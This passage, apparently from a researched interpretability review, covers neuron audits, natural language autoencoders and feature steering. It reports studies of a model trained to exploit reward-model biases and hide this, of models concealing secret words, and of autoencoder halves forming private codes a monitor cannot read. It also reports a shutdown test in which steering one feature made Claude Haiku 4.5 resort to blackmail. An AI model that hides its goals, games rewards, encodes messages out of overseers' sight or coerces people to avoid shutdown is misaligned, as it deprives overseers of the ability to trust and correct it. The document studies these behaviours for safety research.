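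The 95% is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the model is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly predict firing in 95 and wrongly predict it in 495, so only about one in six of those predictions would be right. Random passages also make the test easy, as they do for SAE features, because few mention a neighbouring state such as Utah that might also make a "Colorado" neuron fire.

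Writing text that fits a neuron's description and checking whether the neuron fires is a good test of whether the described idea activates it. But the test can't rule out other triggers, and a safety team needs to know about those to predict what else will change when it turns the neuron down.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its output promotes the name "John", which connects the two (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

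In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. For an operator, knowing what a neuron adds is more useful than knowing when it fires, because turning the neuron up or down changes what it adds. Even a correct label can mislead. For example, someone who found the "John" neuron active during a conversation about hacking, and turned it down to discourage hacking, would instead reduce what it adds about the Gospels.

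### How far the audits can be trusted

The share of legible neurons went from 1.7% to about 90% in three years, but the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed, so these figures don't establish a trend. The most controlled comparison comes from an image-recognition model called InceptionV1. Cammarata and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has newer design features but the same size and training data. Retraining the original design still gives messy late layers, so better tools can't be the whole explanation.

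Language models may have benefited from similar changes. OpenAI's researchers found in 2023 that different activation functions improved their scores, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts make activity sparser. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that single neurons in AlexNet, another early image model, gave a less complete and less understandable account than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

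In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) questions how strong Goodfire's sparsity result is. The group points out that the mixture-of-experts model has a shared expert that processes every token, and that Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% among the chosen experts alone. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

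A 2.9% rise in loss may not be trivial either. On the hypothetical curve used earlier to relate loss to training compute, the loss would go from 2.00 to about 2.06, the loss of a model trained with a third of the compute. On this model's real curve, the same rise could correspond to a smaller or larger reduction in compute.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons respond to unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the selectivity there came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Routing also can't explain Cammarata's 90% on Qwen3-32B or the results from Llama 3.1 8B,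 because neither model has experts.

A harder objection is that the results depend on the text used to test the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that an explanation shows its value in unfamiliar situations and asks for tests on gibberish, patterns the model must learn within the prompt, strings known to make models behave oddly, and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI's researchers had the same worry in 2023, since a description based on examples captures a correlation that may not hold on other text. Attribution graphs fill up with error nodes on a strange prompt, which alerts the researcher, but the researcher gets no such warning when a neuron's description is wrong.

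The 90% figure also needs an independent check. inneratom-ai has said it will run a labelling study to test it.

### What changes as models grow

OpenAI's 2023 method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers were harder to explain. If that were still true, the most capable models would be the least legible. But Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible across that range. Small versions had general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

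This would help an operator who wants precise control, but general control would be harder because the operator would have to adjust all the specific car neurons together, as with feature splitting in SAEs.

Legible neurons are also less useful when there are too many to read. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep active on a token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each of the four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about 20 times as many active.

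| Family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion (100 times) | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion (23 times) | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion (7 times) | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion (4 times) | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

To follow what a model does with a single token, someone would have to read a large number of neurons, even in the smallest models. That number grows more slowly than the model in every family, but for the largest Gemma 3 it reaches 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, reading them all would take 33 days of nonstop work. AI agents can read faster, though someone then has to decide which of their findings matter.

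These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because those circuits had to preserve only one choice between two words, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve nearly all of the model's next-token predictions. An operator interested in one narrow behaviour may therefore need to understand only a few hundred neurons, even in a large model. Nobody has shown that this holds for broad behaviours such as honesty, which could involve far more of the network.

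### From names to an account of the whole

Critics of Cammarata's essay have focused on this gap between parts and whole. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because knowing what each part does doesn't explain how the parts work together.

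The first difficulty is that neurons share the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and that compression is needed far more in the stream than in the neurons. She also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into components and found fewer working components in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons. If she is right, each neuron can have a clear function even though features overlap in the stream.

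In Qwen3-8B, 442,368 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 108 neurons per dimension, so most of their output vectors must overlap. We can measure the overlap between two vectors by the squared cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). However the network arranges the vectors, a neuron's overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 107 on average. Each overlap can be tiny, but pushing one neuron still amounts to pushing many others slightly.

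The connections between neurons are harder to read than the neurons themselves. Researchers can measure how strongly one neuron directly affects a later one by multiplying the first neuron's output vector by the second's input weights. Qwen3-8B has about 95 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, more than ten times its number of parameters, so training can't have set each connection separately. The likely result, described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), is that many connections are interference, which is either irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harmful to it, and that two units that are never active together can still have a strong connection that looks meaningful. Turner, Wu and Batson expect this problem even with perfectly named units. They also still regard neurons as polysemantic, contrary to Goodfire's view.

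Much remains to be explained even after the interference is removed. Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons for subject-verb agreement, one of the simplest rules in English grammar, and needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

Small errors in the descriptions can also add up to a large error in the prediction when many neurons have opposing effects. Suppose 1,000 neurons each raise a model's tendency to refuse a request by 0.01, and another 900 each lower it by 0.01. The total effect is 10 − 9 = 1. If an operator describes 95% of the first group correctly but wrongly believes the other 50 neurons have nothing to do with refusal, the predicted total is 0.5, half the true value.

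A shortage of named directions is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on dials. As with SAE features, a small share of the neurons could span the whole residual stream, and single neurons can have clear effects. When Arora and colleagues changed the activity of one "say a capital" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's top answer changed from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

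Predicting the effect of changing a neuron is harder. In the *Neuron Persona Library* (2026), researchers turned each neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. When many neurons share a behaviour, however, changing one may have too little effect. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. An operator could read the labels of all these neurons, turn down the most relevant one, and still get the same answer.

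## How much of an activation can be put into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short passages of English, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Its reconstruction score therefore seems to show how much of an activation can be put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. SAEs and neuron audits instead label a model's small units one by one, so people have to work out what the units mean together.

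### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text. Its fixed prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. Researchers replace the numbers that normally represent that token with the activation, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.

The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. Its only input is the passages, and a final linear step converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

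Plain copies of the model train badly, because the verbalizer has never encountered an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off partway and lists what a language model would most need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude never sees the activations, so its lists are guesses based on the text.

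Reinforcement learning follows. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. In its basic form, the reward for a description z is

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor keeps training too, so that its output gets closer to h.

This reward doesn't require the text to make sense. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore keep the warm start and add a penalty (a KL divergence) that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from their values just after the warm start.

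### How much the text preserves

After the warm start alone, the fraction of variance explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4. This fraction then rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached between 0.6 and 0.8, with Opus 4.6 the lowest at 0.61. Scores for open models vary more, partly because their training data and budgets differ.

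| Model | Who trained the NLA | After the warm start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | An independent team | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | An independent researcher | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The independent team used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, whose own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.75.

These figures aren't comparable with the 65% or more of variance that SAEs explained in Claude 3 Sonnet. NLA training scales every activation to the same length, so the score covers only the activation's direction. The models also differ, and the Claude NLAs mostly read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, while the Sonnet SAEs read the middle layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on the same layer of one model, but they compared them as auditing tools, not by variance explained.

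### Why the score doesn't measure legible content

When an NLA scores 0.7, people may still be able to read less than 70% of the activation, because the text may contain information that no reader would notice. A description can run to about 500 tokens. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, a description of that length can hold up to 8,600 bits, far more than ordinary English conveys in the same space. Even the order of five passages could encode information, since there are 120 ways to arrange them.

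Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly with each change, and the drop didn't grow during training.

However, the two halves of an NLA can develop a private code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the two halves settled on false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording, which suggests a private code. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a similar swap on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, and found signs of private codes in Gemma's but not in Qwen's.

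False statements are much more common than codes. In descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, roughly 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A mistake like this can still help the reconstructor, because even the wrong chronicle indicates that the text is about Korean history.

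The independent team working on Qwen2.5-7B tested an extreme case by asking Claude to write false statements for the warm start. The resulting NLA scored only 0.33 after the warm start, but reinforcement learning raised its score to 0.68, close to the normal NLA's 0.70. After reinforcement learning, a model judged 0.7% of the claims from the NLA trained on false statements to be true, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which had started at 21%.

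One reason may be that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to write only the part of the description about the end of the text scored 0.67, so the rest may add little to the score.

Reinforcement learning removed statements that didn't help reconstruction. When the team added the sentence "Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, it disappeared within 100 training iterations. Training may therefore remove an irrelevant bias in the warm start, but a false detail that helps the reconstructor can stay.

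Researchers disagree about how much the specific claims in a description matter. Dingeto changed 1,517 claims, one at a time, in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, and only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little damage to the reconstruction, but masking their content words destroyed it, so Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score mostly reflects the description's gist. The 2% is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

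The researcher working on Qwen3.6-27B found almost the opposite. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the score by 0.22, while rewriting its topics and style lowered it by 0.07. But the replacements changed many details at once, and some also changed the subject, such as one that turned a mapping service into a payments company. The two results may therefore be compatible.

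The share of an activation that can be put into words could also be larger than the score. A description might correctly state something that the reconstructor fails to use, and a longer text or more training might capture more. Some facts that matter to people also account for very little variance. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B. Results on every test of usefulness improved over the first 100 iterations. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which method the model had used on a maths problem, although reconstruction was still improving. An auditor might therefore prefer an NLA with a lower score.

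### Rewarding accurate descriptions

If the reward permits false details, one remedy is to change it. The researcher working on Qwen3.6-27B added a bonus for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the original text. Over 800 further steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, while the variance explained barely changed (0.413 before, 0.419 after). The bonus counts only exact matches, so a description can still earn it by attaching a name from the text to a false claim.

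Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to judge descriptions of activations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate but somewhat less likely to mention a concept the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they used it only for the last 50 iterations.

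In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to recover the original text from an activation instead of rebuilding the activation itself. Training favours outputs that let another model answer questions about the text's gist and details. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the system scored 0.63 on gist and 0.62 on detail, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the best earlier method they tested. They didn't test NLAs. The higher scores came with clumsier text, and in more than a third of outputs at least half the four-token sequences were repeats.

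All three remedies reward accuracy about the text the model was reading, which an operator can usually read for themselves. They don't check the claims an operator most needs, which are about what the model inferred or intended. A verbalizer that becomes more accurate about names may also become more accurate about intentions, but nobody has shown this.

### What people can learn from a description

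Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested informativeness in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. It did best on four of the five tests although it explained the least variance, but the models differ too much for a fair comparison. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that NLAs reveal anything hard to get another way.

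Bazzani and Mossing came closer to showing that. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the NLA added information that was in the smaller model's activations but not in its answers.

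NLAs can also reveal something a model has learned to hide. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for models trained to conceal a secret word, between 14% and 27% of the descriptions contained the word, depending on the base model. Few contained another model's secret word. Someone would probably notice the word after reading many descriptions, but usually not from just one.

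The auditing benchmark is closer to real safety work. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to exploit known biases in reward models (the models that grade answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to identify this as the root cause of the model's behavior. With an NLA but no access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as with other tools. SAEs had features for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

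Even with an NLA, most of these investigations failed. An NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the answer almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help them. Results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Anthropic still found NLAs useful for suggesting hypotheses, so it used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

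Denamganaï set a harder test, in which a reader has to tell a true account of a conversation from similar but false ones. He first proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee success on this test. If a verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead every reader.

He then gave a language model the NLA's description and measured how much it helped, on a scale from 0% (no better than a description of another conversation) to 100% (always choosing correctly). The description scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while the transcript scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were far better for identifying which of several unrelated conversations an activation came from. This fits how NLAs are trained, since the reward doesn't depend on whether a description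 rules anything out.

A transcript can't settle whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer. Denamganaï determined this by running the models again without the hint. A linear probe could then recover from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that better NLAs didn't do better on a similar test, and suggested that activations may contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least in his two models, the activations contained the information and the descriptions left it out. An operator who already knows what to look for may therefore do better with a probe trained on labelled examples.

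### Other layers and modified models

Each NLA is trained on one layer of one model, and training takes a lot of computing. The NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half to train on 16 high-end graphics processors. Another independent researcher trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts. From layer 10 to layer 25, the variance explained stayed above zero, and the reconstructions matched their own texts better than they matched shuffled ones. In the first two layers and the last one, they matched their own texts no better than shuffled ones. A few NLAs might therefore cover most of a model, although a score just above zero means only that the text gives a better estimate of the activation than the average activation does.

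Reading several layers together may work better. When Bazzani and Mossing gave activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B to the verbalizer, it became better at detecting concepts they had added at an early layer. It still rebuilt only layer 24, so the reward did little to encourage descriptions of anything that didn't help with that layer.

An operator may also want to keep using an NLA after further training has changed the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works on four open models. NLAs for the Qwen and Gemma models still worked well after light modifications. For Llama 3.3 70B, the variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the new training. Qwen's NLA was unusable on a version of the model that had extensive further training on code.

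### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so in principle an operator could change a model by editing a sentence. The operator could use any concept they have words for, including those missing from a dictionary of features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words such as "carrot", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs, Δ, to the real activation h:

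new h = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's own length. At an α of 0.5 or more the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the activation preserves whatever the text leaves out. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the description omits the third number, so the reconstructor returns (3, 4, 0). If it returns (3, 1, 0) for the edited description, the difference is (0, −3, 0). Adding that to the activation gives (3, 1, 2), which keeps the third number. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would give (3, 1, 0) and lose the 2.

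When the team replaced the entire activation in Opus 4.6, the rhyme didn't change. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and replacement consistently produced "mouse". Choosing the right layer can therefore matter more than preserving the whole activation.

The word "mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the push might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random push. It still always answered with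 a number. Small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and it didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose its number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues for a weaker reading. The push carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show that the edited state affects the choice, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

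The distinction matters to someone who wants to know what else the edit will change, though not to an operator who only wants odd numbers. A changed belief about rewards could affect many other tasks, while a tendency towards odd numbers probably wouldn't. These two demonstrations don't settle that question. The team also didn't set out to beat existing steering methods, and nobody has yet shown how many behaviours edited descriptions can control.

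## What happens when features are turned up or down

Golden Gate Claude and the rabbit rhyme show that steering can work in cases researchers picked. To find out how often it works, they need to test many concepts chosen in advance and score every method the same way.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tested two layers in each model, and for each layer they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Google's SAE features. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its replies to ten ordinary requests. Methods that learn from examples received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

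A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0 too. A reply that scores 1 for the concept and 2 for the others gets 1.5, while one that is full of the concept but ignores the request gets nothing. For each concept, half of the requests served to choose the best strength for each steering method, and the other half supplied the final score. These are the averages for the 9B model:

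| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns small edits to the activations | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that learns small additions to the weights | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one direction, trained both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.63 | 0.40 |
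| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that best separates texts with and without the concept | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Across all four layers, SAE features scored an average of 0.165 and prompting scored 0.894. If every successful reply had scored 1.5, about one in nine replies would have succeeded with SAE features and about six in ten with prompting.

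Methods that detected a concept well often steered badly. Linear probes scored 0.94 for detection, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but they were among the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The best detectors may have detected something that merely accompanies the concept.

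Missing coverage doesn't explain the low SAE scores, because the concepts came from the labels of existing features, so each concept had a matching feature, at least in name. Steering with a single direction was also possible at these layers, since ReFT-r1 does this and averaged 0.543. In the toy model of reach, the SAE features would be dials that point too far from the direction that matters. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

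When a dial fails, different experiments can identify the cause:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has no feature for the concept | Train a direction on labelled examples and compare it with all the features at the same layer | The trained direction works, but no feature or small group of features does |
| The label is wrong | Steer the feature on varied prompts and have someone describe the changes without seeing the label | The changes are consistent but don't match the label |
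| The push is too weak or too strong | Try a wide range of strengths, both up and down | The intended change appears at some strengths, before the text breaks down |

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates the feature, not the feature's effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most strongly promotes. The feature's input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on those tokens.

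For the output score, they pushed the feature hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest as the next word. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the push − P without it

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

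In the first half of both Gemma models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few features anywhere scored high on both. An operator who chooses features by what activates them will therefore often pick ones that can't steer the model.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test from "AxBench" on the 9B model. Using only features with an output score of at least 0.1, they found that SAE steering scored 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31, close to LoRA's scores and up to three times the original SAE scores.

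Some of this improvement did not come from choosing features. When Arad and colleagues ran the test with all the features, they got 0.29 and 0.39, well above the original 0.19 and 0.14. They suggest that the requests differed or the judging model was inconsistent. At layer 31, this unexplained difference makes up three quarters of the total gain. They copied the other methods' scores from the original study, so those scores might also have risen in a new run.

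Filtering also changes what the test measures. The original test measures how well an operator can produce a given concept with the feature named after it. After filtering, the average covers only concepts whose features passed. In a random sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Filtering doesn't help an operator who wants to produce one of the excluded concepts. The output score may also miss useful features for broad behaviours such as flattery, because it depends on particular words and flattery has no typical next word.

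Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They also used sparser SAEs and tried many strengths for each feature.

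On several forums, this brought SAE steering level with the LoRA score from "AxBench". It still fell short of prompting, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines holds only for the weaker ones. Prompting improved as well, probably because the new labels were simpler. But most of the gap between SAE features and prompting closed on the concept score alone, which ignores fluency and whether the reply answers the request. The features could produce the topic, but they lost points mainly because they made replies less fluent or less responsive to the request.

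Jørgensen and Hansen attribute part of the difference to steering strength, saying that the original test used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept, so better labels are a likelier explanation. Removing the output-score filter changed the results only modestly. This suggests that when a feature's activity closely matches a topic in human-labelled text, the feature usually helps to produce that topic too. The procedure keeps only the best matches, so this result applies to topics that the dictionary represents well.

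Feature splitting can also hide features that are useful for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studied methods that rank features by how differently they behave on two sets of texts, then steer with the top 100 or more together. Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 of 100 features and replaced the rest with features chosen at random from slightly lower ranks. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original. Several low-ranked features also pointed in much the same direction as a probe for the target behaviour, as one would expect if a concept had split into several features and only some of them had ranked highly.

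Adding the closest neighbours of the top features usually helped slightly. In Llama 2 7B, the best method's success at making text less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Even without them, most of these combinations of features beat the plain difference in means, which had beaten single SAE features in "AxBench". Single features may do worse because each covers only part of a concept, but Liu and colleagues didn't steer with features one at a time, so their results don't show this. An operator who turns up a hundred features at once can no longer predict the result by reading one label.

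### Labels that don't describe what a feature causes

Two features can look the same but have different effects. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model what colour grass is. Two features active on the prompt fired on text about green and promoted green-related words. Turning down one changed nothing, but turning down the other changed the answer from green to red.

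The results differed because the two features connect to different later features. The first feeds features that write colour codes for web pages, such as the digits in "#6dbe5b". The second feeds features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the researchers asked for green's colour code instead, turning down the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The first feature's label was too broad, and the first experiment had used a prompt that didn't reveal its effect.

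To find these connections, Goel, Kauvar and Turner combined the strength of the direct link between two features with statistics on how often they are active together. This should filter out much of the interference between features that are never active together.

They then tested whether the connections help predict which features steer the model. They built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that steered the model on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the steering feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

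| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when given the information that researchers normally use to label features. There were only ten groups, and they were deliberately hard because their members looked alike. The best score is still far from 0, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

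Researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it. Turning up that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. A safety team that tested only one of the others might have concluded that desperation played no part in the behaviour.

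A label can also predict a feature's effect correctly at one strength and incorrectly at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength of features and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature fired most strongly when the model was denying that it had thoughts or feelings. From this label alone, one would expect turning the feature up to increase denials and turning it down to reduce them.

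Steering in either direction lowered the share of replies with a denial, from 87.5% without steering to 73% at a strength of −500 and 34% at +500. At +500 the model often wrote like a philosopher, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination". Most of these replies soon became repetitive, so part of the change came from steering damaging the model's output.

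The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where turning down a similar feature reduced denials from 97% to 61% and left the text as varied as normal. The model also spoke as "we" in every reply, up from 6% before. An operator who turned this feature down to remove disclaimers would have partly succeeded, but would also have changed the model's voice, which the feature's label gave no reason to expect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in the Qwen model and found no other clean switch of this kind. However, adjusting many of those features broke the text before a switch could have appeared, so it is unknown how common such switches are.

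### Steering with single neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer about as well as trained methods do. They chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they add to the residual stream, which avoids the mistake of relying on input alone. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons from their descriptions. The method needs no dictionary or labelled examples.

This result weakens the case that poor steering comes from a lack of nameable directions. For the behaviours tested, the models already contained neurons that could steer them, and the difficulty was choosing the right ones. Neurons were less effective at detecting harmful text, where they usually beat keyword searches but lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Linear probes were good at detection but bad at steering.

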